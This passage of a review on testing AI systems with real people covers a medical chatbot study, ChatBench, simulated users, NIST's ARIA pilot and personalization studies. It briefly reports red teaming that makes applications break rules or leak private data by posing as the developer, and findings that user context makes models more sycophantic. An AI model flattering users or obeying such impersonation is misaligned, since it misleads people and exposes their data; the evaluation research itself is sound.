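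Some participants never gave the models all the medical facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the scenario. In seven of these, the user added more later. One participant with a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing symptoms. One gave a participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

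GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, yet only about half as many participants named one at the end. The models often listed several possibilities, and lay users had to decide which to believe. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. The GPT-4o figures suggest that this explains only about half of the drop, since the other half came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

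Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, using the same scenarios. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Testing only with simulated patients would have shown just over half of the drop from 94.9%. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, concludes from the study that testers need real people, ideally patients with their own health problems.

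### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using multiple-choice questions with one right answer, whereas people can disagree about which conditions are relevant to a set of symptoms. It used 396 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Of those questions, 228 were in mathematics at three levels, 84 were in physics and 84 were about moral scenarios.

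For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, answering three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Some had to attempt each of the nine alone first, while others could use the chatbot straight away. The researchers prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, to imitate people who have a question in their heads.

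They also put every question to the models alone, 50 times per method. In the method closest to ordinary use, called free text, the model received the question and its answer options and could reply however it liked. GPT-4o then picked out the answer. The table compares these results with those of people who could use the chatbot straight away:

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone (free text) | Together |
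| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% |
| Elementary maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 40% | 41% | 46% |
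| Physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, people did much better with GPT-4o's help, but still worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone in maths and 23 points higher on moral scenarios, though on those scenarios people did at least as well without any help.

The gap between the two models' scores shrank from 25 percentage points when the models were tested alone to 9 when people used them, and to 5 among people who had attempted the questions first. Someone choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might decide differently after seeing the scores people achieved with each.

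The model's own score also predicted poorly which questions people would get right. Across individual questions, its correlation with the joint score was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two tests had measured the same thing.

Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user typing the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem. In most of these conversations, unlike in the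 health study, the model never gave the user a correct answer to accept or ignore.

The ban on pasting probably contributed to this. A student with a worksheet can paste or photograph the question, so the free-text score may be the better predictor for that student. The joint score is more informative about questions that nobody has written down yet.

### Two versions of the model's own score

Many leaderboards require a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. When Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on high school maths, it scored 49%, compared with 85% without that restriction. People using GPT-4o scored 70%. Adding a person therefore seems to raise the score by 21 points or lower it by 15, depending on which of the model's two scores is used for comparison.

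This affects a later analysis of the same data, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026). It used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and, separately, with AI, allowing for the difficulty of each question. It estimates that people gained 16 percentage points from Llama and 24 from GPT-4o. The two abilities were related but distinct, correlating at 0.64 in the group with the most precise measurements. Weaker problem-solvers gained the most. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the chatbot might know did better with it, but no better alone. A joint score therefore depends partly on who is in the panel, and a tester can't assume that good problem-solvers will also be good at using a chatbot.

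Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which they say scored 71%. That matches ChatBench's average over all the questions when GPT-4o answered with a single letter. But when it answered in free text, which is more realistic, GPT-4o did better alone than with a person. It averaged about 87% alone, while people who could use it straight away averaged about 78%.

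The same problem may affect their finding that people improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone. A model that fails when it can write only one letter might succeed when it can write out its working. In a ChatBench pilot, people changed a wrong answer to a right one after using a chatbot in 66 cases, and in 63 of those the chatbot had given the new answer. Those users may have helped the chatbot reach the right answer by asking good questions, but they seldom had to overrule it. The gain over people working alone doesn't depend on how the model is scored.

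### Training a model on users' messages

Studies with hundreds of people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on the participants' conversations about 237 of the questions, then had it discuss the other 159 with each chatbot. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and how often real users got a question right:

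| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone (free text) | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on ChatBench | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user was a worse predictor than a test with no user, mainly because it didn't make the mistakes that people make. Training helped considerably, but for Llama the result was only slightly better than the free-text score, which is much easier to obtain. Predictions for individual questions were still off by 15 to 17 percentage points on average, although some of that is noise, since a question could have as few as five real answers. The simulator was also tested on the same two chatbots whose conversations it had learned from, so the results don't show whether it works for a new chatbot, which a developer would want to know.

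Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, explain why assistant models make poor simulated users. Developers train these models to be cooperative and to write complete, well-organised replies, and the models keep these habits when told to play a user. They state the problem clearly, accept suggestions to talk about something else, and rarely end the conversation. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. Larger assistant models were not reliably better at playing users.

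The researchers therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant, and trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. UserLM-8b learned to turn the summary into messages, respond to the assistant and decide when to stop. It stayed in the user's role 94% of the time and used more varied wording than GPT-4o.

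Naous and colleagues then had both models play users who needed help with maths problems or short programs. GPT-4o, the assistant each time, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so there is no human result to compare it with. UserLM-8b also repeated necessary information and left out optional details more often than the other simulators did, and it often added its own demands, such as a particular name for a function. Real users may do these things too, but perhaps less often.

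UserLM-8b may not be more realistic in general. In their study of customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues rated 31 simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled the 451 human participants. The best scored 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM-8b put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

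The customer-service system succeeded with 63.6% of the human participants. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, but worse with UserLM-8b than with people. UserLM-8b had been trained on brief summaries, so the complicated instructions for its role were unfamiliar, and Zhou and colleagues think it struggled with them. A lower score for the system therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated user is more realistic.

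The choice of model to play the customer can also change a system's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points in a study by Seshadri and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That seems a sensible use of a limited budget, as long as the tester is willing to drop the simulated result when it differs from the human one.

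### Old models and supplied problems

The chatbots in the health study and ChatBench date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either study with people and 2026 models. Riedl and Weidmann, writing in November 2026, still used the original ChatBench conversations. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. Better models may be able to interpret vague messages or prompt users for missing details, but they still can't take into account a symptom that the user hasn't mentioned.

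Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, used scripted patients rather than people to test how three models available in July 2026 handle incomplete messages. One script began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a potentially life-threatening combination. Across four such cases, the models' first replies included home-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illnesses or regular medicines.

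A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early advice in all 12 conversations. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The researchers ran each script once per model and condition, so the results show that this can happen but not how often. A larger study by Breda and colleagues provides some support for asking first. Among people describing their own symptoms, chatbots that conducted an interview gave more accurate diagnoses than one that let the user lead.

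At least one newer study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), has people work on a set task with a more recent model. In it, 78 people in teams of three forecast real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. Only 14 teams had help from one of four language models, which included Gemini 3 Pro. That is three to four teams per model on average, too few to say much about any one model.

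In the health study and ChatBench, the researchers also supplied the problem. Real patients know their own symptoms better than participants know the symptoms in a written scenario, but patients have to work out for themselves what is worth mentioning. Participants in the health study were given a neat summary in which a doctor had already picked out what was important.

Participants also had little at stake. ChatBench paid $5 for about 25 minutes of work, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Chang and colleagues compared pilots with and without the bonus and found it raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They acknowledge that people might behave differently if they wanted the answer for themselves. We can't infer from the effect of a 10-cent bonus how differently someone would behave when deciding whether to go to hospital.

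Outside a study, people also decide whether to consult a chatbot. ChatBench required participants to send at least one message for each of the nine questions, even when they already knew the answer, so its averages include conversations that would not otherwise have happened.

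## Public programmes for testing AI in the field

The health study and ChatBench were one-off experiments on models that soon went out of date. Repeating such tests on the systems people currently use would take steady funding, standing panels of participants and an organisation to run them. Several groups have called for such institutions, and NIST, the US standards agency, has tried a small version.

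### Lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) looked at how other industries came to test their products rigorously. They concluded that tests should track performance in real use, that testers should keep revising what they measure, and that the institutions that do this work need funding. AI testing was a long way from this. In a count they cite, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the systems.

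AI systems can be tested for harm before release and then tracked in real use. Engineers simulate an aeroplane before anyone flies it, and drug developers run staged tests before treating patients. Some side effects appear only after a drug's release, so health workers, patients and manufacturers report them to public databases. Reports to one US database helped researchers discover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

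Such reports can also change testing before release. Another US database included reports of medical device failures that depended on patients' race, which led to new guidance on who should take part in device trials.

Weidinger and colleagues want a similar feedback loop for AI. In one of their examples, monitoring shows that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. A benchmark that only runs the code would miss this. Testers could add a measure of the code's readability and use it on the next model before release. Weidinger and colleagues mention Clio and WildBench as promising steps towards such a loop. OpenAI's later comparison of its forecasts with real rates of misbehaviour is another, though it takes place inside one company.

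Car safety shows why measures need revising. Early efforts focused on drivers, with licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so campaigners and regulators turned to seat belts and the design of the car. In Europe, the idea of a safe car later came to include the safety of people it might hit. Testers of language models face a similar problem when they measure something such as misinformation. They can check a model's output for factual errors, but they need studies with people to learn whether readers believe a false statement, and wider research to learn how it spreads.

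Weidinger and colleagues also draw on history to argue for institutions. Harvey Wiley, a chemist at the agency that became the US Food and Drug Administration, spent several years testing the effects of food chemicals on volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". Weidinger and colleagues argue that nobody could have run such long experiments without a central agency. They also cite an official estimate that car safety measures saved 613,501 American lives between 1960 and 2012. AI testing is also becoming expensive. Running the HELM benchmark once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

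Weidinger and colleagues accept that chatbots differ from drugs and cars. Developers design chatbots for an open-ended range of uses, the same input can produce different outputs, and people may form relationships with them over months. The analogy is also weak on the reporting of harm. A teenager with chest pain is likely to see a doctor, who can ask about recent vaccinations, but a woman who gives up on a benefits claim because a chatbot wrongly told her she didn't qualify may never find out there was anything to report. To detect such failures, researchers would have to observe what people do with a chatbot's answers.

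### Effects that come after the answer

*Reality Check*, a proposal by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), separates the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. If a tool summarises reports for office staff, its summaries, accurate or not, are first-order effects. A second-order effect might be that the staff get more done, or that they stop reading the reports carefully. A third-order effect might be that many employers hire fewer people to read reports.

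The paper matches four kinds of evaluation to these effects:

| Approach | Effects covered | Example of a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | First-order | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | Do its summaries provide value for users? |
| Verification and validation | First- and second-order | Does it classify material as the vendor claims? |
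| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

Governments and charities use programme evaluation to find out whether a policy has worked. The paper also distinguishes where researchers gather their evidence: *in silico* (on a computer), *in vitro* (in a laboratory) or *in situ* (in the natural setting). Benchmarking takes place only on a computer, while programme evaluation uses laboratories and natural settings.

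The boundaries between the orders are loose. The paper's summary counts changes to the workforce as second-order, and much of the argument divides effects only into immediate and later ones. The table still helps someone buying a system see which questions they can't answer with a benchmark, however well designed it is.

### What a field test requires

Schwartz and colleagues propose field testing to collect evidence about second-order effects. In the scheme they describe, hundreds or thousands of recruited people use an AI system over several sessions under "semi-controlled conditions", and researchers study what the people do as well as what the system writes. A field test should have:

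- repeated sessions over days or weeks, so that researchers can see how people adapt to the system
- random assignment and blinding, to reduce bias
- surveys, logs and performance measures alongside the system's output
- scenarios that balance natural conditions with participants' safety
- the usual protections for people who take part in research
- descriptive annotation of the conversations

Participants will know that they are using a chatbot, but blinding can keep them from knowing whose it is. Descriptive annotation means recording what happened in a conversation, such as whether a user received private information, instead of only marking the answer right or wrong.

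The researchers would combine field tests with red teaming. If a red teamer gets a system to leak private data by pretending to be its developer, a field test can show whether ordinary users ever cause the same leak by accident. They also expect field tests to be harder to cheat on than benchmarks, because a developer can't easily predict what thousands of people will type.

A few weeks of sessions might show that people have stopped checking a chatbot's answers, but can't show what happens to an occupation over ten years. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically lead to conclusions about democracy or the economy. They suggest testing hubs where universities, companies and civil society groups would work on questions from outside organisations. Members of the public would help define the problems and take part in the tests.

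### The ARIA pilot

NIST had already begun something similar. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, described a programme in which developers submit applications and NIST finds people to use them. (Reva Schwartz is the first author of both this plan and *Reality Check*.) Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Developers had to build each application for at least one of three scenarios, each of which stood for a more serious risk:

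| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits the user's diet and allergies | Working less well for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

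Every application had to go through model testing, red teaming and field testing. The test materials that NIST (2025) published show how these worked for the Meal Planner. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. These were followed by requests for a vegetarian version, a meal for eight people and a version for someone with coeliac disease, and by a complaint that the recipe had no cheese.

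Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest an ingredient the user couldn't eat. The application could also fail by withholding food information it should have provided. Testing for this matters because an application that refused every request would be useless, even though it would never suggest a dangerous recipe.

Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet or preferences, writing their own messages and sending as many as they wanted. Before each scenario, they had a "free play" session in which they could ask about any topic. The plan was not to tell them which application they were using. Afterwards, they rated its answers for helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, and said how likely they were to cook the meal.

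Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues from the three kinds of test. In 111 of 964 annotations about risk, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken its rules.

The plan was for hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running, and far fewer in the pilot. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Branching Out* that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers supplied the pilot's user ratings. Most of them were therefore trying to make the applications fail, and the evidence about ordinary use comes from very few people. NIST also instructed testers to go through each scenario once, so the pilot couldn't show how people adapt over days or weeks.

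### How ARIA calculates a score

NIST combined the results using what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom of the tree, and each level above summarises the one below. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. The pilot measured only the risk that an application doesn't do its job properly or consistently. The calculation has four steps:

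1. Combine the answers to each question into one score for that question.
2. Combine the question scores into one score from the annotators and another from the testers, using the median for field testers' ratings and the mean elsewhere. Model testing has no human testers, so it has only an annotators' score.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores to get a result for each kind of test.
4. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

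For the field test of the Meal Planner application, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the testers' was 2.03, which gives about 2.80. Red teaming gave 3.39 and model testing 6.30, so the overall score is 6.30. NIST published these examples:

| Kind of test | Application A: Pathfinder | Application B: TV Spoilers | Application C: Meal Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
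| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't be meaningfully compared with each other, because each covers a different application and task. Within a column, results differed by kind of test. Scripted prompts made applications A and B look less risky than people's use did, but made application C look far riskier.

Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for application C. Its users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may have trouble with automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The score also rests on a small sample. It matters to a developer which explanation is right, because the application needs improving if users missed its faults, but the test does if the prompts were unrealistic.

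Taking the highest result is cautious, because a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. But it also means that application C's overall score comes entirely from scripted prompts, which is odd in a programme set up to learn from people's use.

Some of the lower-level scores are also hard to interpret. Field testers' ratings gave application B a risk score of 5.00, which Greenberg and colleagues say may suggest dissatisfaction. But most of those ratings used a seven-point scale, whose midpoint converts to exactly 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the typical tester may have been neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. In field testing, the three applications also received almost identical scores for superfluous information (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42), although they did different jobs. The annotators made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, so these scores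 probably reflect the annotation procedure more than the applications.

The pilot is most useful as a trial of the method. With the tree, readers can trace an overall score back to the kind of test and the question that produced it, which they can't do with a single benchmark score. Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the applications, because the method doesn't yet account for uncertainty. According to the 2024 plan, ARIA isn't meant for certification or oversight.

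NIST doesn't appear to have published results from a full-scale round. In September 2026, it published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. In August, it had asked for comments on a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In July, Bennet (2026) reported the launch of a separate voluntary programme that is closer to ordinary benchmarking. Developers submit models, and NIST compares them on common datasets that nobody can use for training, according to CDO Magazine. These projects may help many organisations, but they don't provide the thousands of field testers in the original plan.

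### FRAME and user entropy

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) sets out plans for a newer initiative, FRAME (the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation), which aims to recruit panels on that scale. Virginia State University hosts FRAME, and Civitaas Insights, a firm to which Schwartz and Waters both belong, manages it.

The plan centres on what Gabriella Waters calls user entropy, the variety in how people word their requests, interpret the answers and fit a system into their own work. Entropy has an exact formula in information theory, but Schwartz and Waters give none for user entropy, so the term is better read as a name for this variety than as a measurement of it. They compare users to the host of a disease and the model to the agent that causes it. The model varies too, because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. FRAME would record the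 variation between users, which a benchmark tries to remove.

A trial would work like this:

1. A sponsor brings a question. A transport company, for example, might want to know which parts of planning routes and notifying customers can run without a human dispatcher.
2. FRAME's members and the sponsor write realistic scenarios.
3. A remote panel works through the scenarios with a commercial AI system. Participants may use the system as they normally would, and they can ignore it or give up. The software records their steps, and they describe what they did with the answers.
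4. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios without any people.
5. People and a language model each label both sets of sessions, using the same scoring guide.
6. FRAME turns the labels into indicators for the sponsor and publishes some of them.

The fifth step produces four sets of labels. Suppose that in the scripted sessions a chatbot always rebooks a passenger who has missed a connection, but a third of the panel gives up when the chatbot asks for a booking number. Comparing the panel with the scripts reveals the problem. Suppose also that human scorers label those conversations "abandoned", while the scoring model counts the users' silence as satisfaction. Comparing the two sets of labels for the panel shows that the company can't rely on automatic scoring to find this failure.

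FRAME plans six families of indicators:

- how much people use the systems, and which groups use them
- how people work with them, including rework, workarounds and over-reliance
- how well they work for different groups, such as speakers of other dialects or people who use assistive technology
- early signs of harm in routine use
- value to the organisation, such as faster decisions or fewer complaints
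- longer-term effects on culture and society, such as changes in how people share information

A panel can provide good evidence on some of these, such as the time people spend correcting mistakes. It is poorly suited to the first, because all its members have signed up to work with an AI system. The last family requires repeated studies over a long time, and even then a change within a panel might not reflect a change in society.

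The white paper describes a design and contains no trial results. It doesn't give exact formulas for its measures, which FRAME's members plan to refine and publish once they have validated them. Sponsors pay for trials and suggest questions, but the university's policies govern the methods, the analysis and the decision to publish. This separation protects a study once it has begun, but a sponsor can still choose to pay only for studies of uses where it expects its system to do well.

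### Is a sandbox a natural setting?

All of FRAME's measures come from a sandbox, a controlled online environment in which recruited people work through scenarios that stand in for real situations. Schwartz and Waters nevertheless call the evaluation "in situ", contrasting it with tests on a computer, and elsewhere summarise their approach as observing AI "in the wild". *Reality Check*, which Schwartz also led, defines *in situ* as observing something in its natural location or context, and FRAME's evaluation doesn't meet that definition. A nurse who handles an invented case for a panel uses real expertise, but no patient depends on her decision. The older phrase "semi-controlled conditions" and NIST's "pseudo-real world conditions" describe the method better.

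One good reason for working this way is safety. Researchers can't ethically make someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so FRAME would use milder scenarios that involve some of the same mechanisms. NIST similarly had applications protect the plots of television series instead of real personal information.

Privacy is another obstacle. Newsrooms refused to let the journalists' workshop use their internal material in a public benchmark, and other employers are likely to be as reluctant. FRAME would recreate a workplace's routines in the sandbox and recruit people who know the job, such as nurses or civil servants, so no employer would have to hand over its records.

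Shared scenarios also make results comparable. If one hospital tests a chatbot on appointment letters and another tests a rival on discharge notes, a difference in the results may come from the documents rather than the chatbots. Giving both chatbots the same scenarios rules out that explanation, and researchers can repeat the test when a new version comes out.

When a test uses a stand-in, somebody has to check whether it behaves like the real thing. Protecting a television spoiler resembles protecting a medical secret, because in both cases the application has to answer some questions while withholding certain facts. But a developer may have trained its model much harder to protect patients' records than to protect the ending of *Friends*, and a person looking for a secret may try harder than one who is curious about a plot. An application could therefore reveal spoilers more or less often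 than it would reveal records. Schwartz and Waters themselves warn that stand-ins can mislead when nobody validates them. Greenberg and colleagues list formally validating ARIA's scoring as future work.

The Meal Planner is closer to real use. People do ask chatbots for recipes, and the testers could bring their own allergies and tastes to the task. Even if it proved a poor proxy for unequal treatment in general, it would still be a fairly realistic test of meal planning. Its weakness is that the testers only said how likely they were to cook the meal. They could have been asked in a short message a week later whether they had cooked it.

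Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot paired testers with companies' deployed applications, whereas ARIA's developers had to tune their applications to NIST's scenarios. Testing a deployed application doesn't make the use realistic if a specialist writes the prompts. Applications with different purposes are also hard to compare. Schwartz and Waters similarly object that local pilots rarely collect their findings in a common form.

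Shared scenarios avoid that problem, but FRAME doesn't use organisations' internal data. A sponsor would have to check its own records for the same mistakes and workarounds to find out whether the sandbox results predicted what happens in its offices.

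## The same questions asked from 800 users' own accounts

FRAME's panels would work with a chatbot inside a sandbox, but at home people use accounts that may hold months of stored facts about them. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) argue that these facts matter even for ordinary benchmarks, because a chatbot may answer the same multiple-choice medical question differently for two users, even though the right answer is the same for both. They therefore want researchers to also run benchmarks on personalized chatbots, not only on models that have no information about the user.

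*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, published in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025, describes a hypothetical educational chatbot that passes its offline safety tests. As it builds up memories of a particular child, it might become less factual or less safe than it was in those tests. For the paper, 800 people put the same questions to their own chatbots, and the researchers compared the replies with the models' offline answers.

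### Thirteen questions and two chatbots

In April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, through Prolific. All lived in the United States, and each group of 400 had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their accounts, pasted each question into the chatbot, and pasted the reply into a survey. The survey had only 13 questions because people in a pilot had dropped out of longer ones.

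Nine of the questions were requests for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, haircuts, credit cards and restaurants. Two came from the college medicine part of MMLU, one about mutations in a mouse's DNA and one about blood pressure in the neck and the knee. The last two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of simple moral judgements, and one was about whether a teacher may skip the usual spelling test because the children played soccer at recess.

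For the offline comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models the participants used. They sent them through an API, which lets a program send text to a model without going through the chat product. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each reply, to 1, so the answers varied somewhat even offline.

Few testers can recruit 800 people, so Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of sock puppet. Each puts some background about an imitation user in front of the question:

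- History: a random WildChat conversation of more than four turns
- Retrieval: one of the 100 WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question
- Profile: a description that combines a role, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, with five sentences such as "I have eight grandchildren"

A sock puppet only changes the context available to the model when it answers, whereas ChatBench's simulated users hold a conversation with the model.

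### How to measure variety

The researchers used three measures of how much the recommendations varied. They calculated each measure from 100 replies to one question, with five recommendations per reply, for a total of 500.

The simplest measure counts the different options among the 500. The second, top-5 coverage, takes the five most popular options and works out what share of the replies include each one, on average. A lower figure means more variety. The third is Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly the recommendations are spread:

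H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is one option's share of the 500 recommendations, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all options. H is lowest when every reply names the same five films, which gives each film a share of 1/5 and makes H equal to ln 5, or 1.61. It is highest when all 500 recommendations are different, which gives each a share of 1/500 and makes H equal to ln 500, or 6.21.

The table adds an invented case between the two extremes, in which five favourites each appear in half of the replies and every other recommendation appears once:

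| Case | Different options | Top-5 coverage | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the same five | 5 | 100% | 1.61 |
| Five favourites, the rest all different | 255 | 50% | 4.26 |
| No recommendation appears twice | 500 | 1% | 6.21 |

About 71 equally popular films would produce an entropy of 4.26. The count of 255 makes the middle case look more varied than that, because each film counts once whether one person or 50 people heard about it.

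### What changed when users asked

On all nine questions and all three measures, recommendations varied more in users' accounts than offline. When the question was about companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of offline replies but 35% of replies in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

More varied recommendations don't necessarily suit people better. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues analysed answers from the same 800 users' accounts. (Angelina Wang led both papers.) ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. It suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users and Ethiopian food to only four, although people particularly wanted personalized answers about what to cook.

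Variation in the answers to the benchmark questions is a fault, because a user's memories should affect which restaurant a chatbot recommends but not which DNA sequence it says contains a deletion. On the first MMLU question, the participants' chatbots between them chose all four answers. Some of the field answers to the two MMLU questions never came up offline.

However, the researchers deliberately picked benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently offline. This was a sensible way to test whether personalization can change an answer, since a question the model always gets right would probably have shown no effect. But two such questions can't show how much personalization would change a whole benchmark score.

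### Benchmark scores for ten simulated users

To estimate that, Wang and colleagues ran 514 MMLU questions with sock puppets (simulated users), because putting so many questions through real people's accounts would have cost too much. For each model, they created ten sock puppets with the History method and ten with the Profile method, then compared the highest and lowest scores with those from ten ordinary offline runs.

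The sock puppets' scores varied more than the offline scores. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every sock puppet scored below every offline run. The researchers compared these ranges with a public leaderboard on which the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, scored 80.9% and 80.3%, a difference of about three questions out of 514. First and fifth place were 3.7 percentage points apart, a gap comparable to the variation among the sock puppets.

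With GPT-4o mini, for 23% of the questions, at least one History sock puppet gave an answer that had not appeared in the ten offline runs. For the Profile method, the figure was 13%. With Gemini, the figures were 25% for History and 22% for Profile.

Wang and colleagues conclude that personalization could completely reorder a leaderboard. The ranges alone don't show this, because they didn't run the leading models with sock puppets. If the story of the mayor with eight grandchildren lowers every model's score by two points, the ranking stays the same. Testing the claim would require giving all the leading models the same set of profiles and checking whether different profiles produce different winners.

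They also suggest that the ranges roughly indicate the least variation that real personalization would cause. But real personalization could equally cause less, because the History method puts a stranger's unrelated conversation before an exam question, and the extra text alone may interfere with the model's answer.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of context from 38 people and measured how readily models agreed with the user. Profiles built from users' memories were associated with the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic context that came from no real user. A study of personalization therefore needs a comparison with impersonal text of similar length.

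### How authentic the field evaluation was

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that field evaluations "still fall short of capturing authentic use". They don't explain why, but the survey in their preprint's appendix makes some of the reasons clear.

ChatGPT users followed a link that selected GPT-4o mini, whichever model they normally used. They turned on the memory feature if it was off and counted their stored memories in the list. They then looked at their custom instructions, where users can tell ChatGPT about themselves, and were invited to fill them in. After asking the chatbot "What is my name?", they pasted each of the 13 questions into a new chat.

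Everyone pastes the same questions, which makes the answers comparable but leaves out details people would include if they asked in their own words, such as that they have already seen the obvious films. Starting a new chat each time also removes the messages that would normally lead up to the question, though the chatbot still has whatever it has stored about the user.

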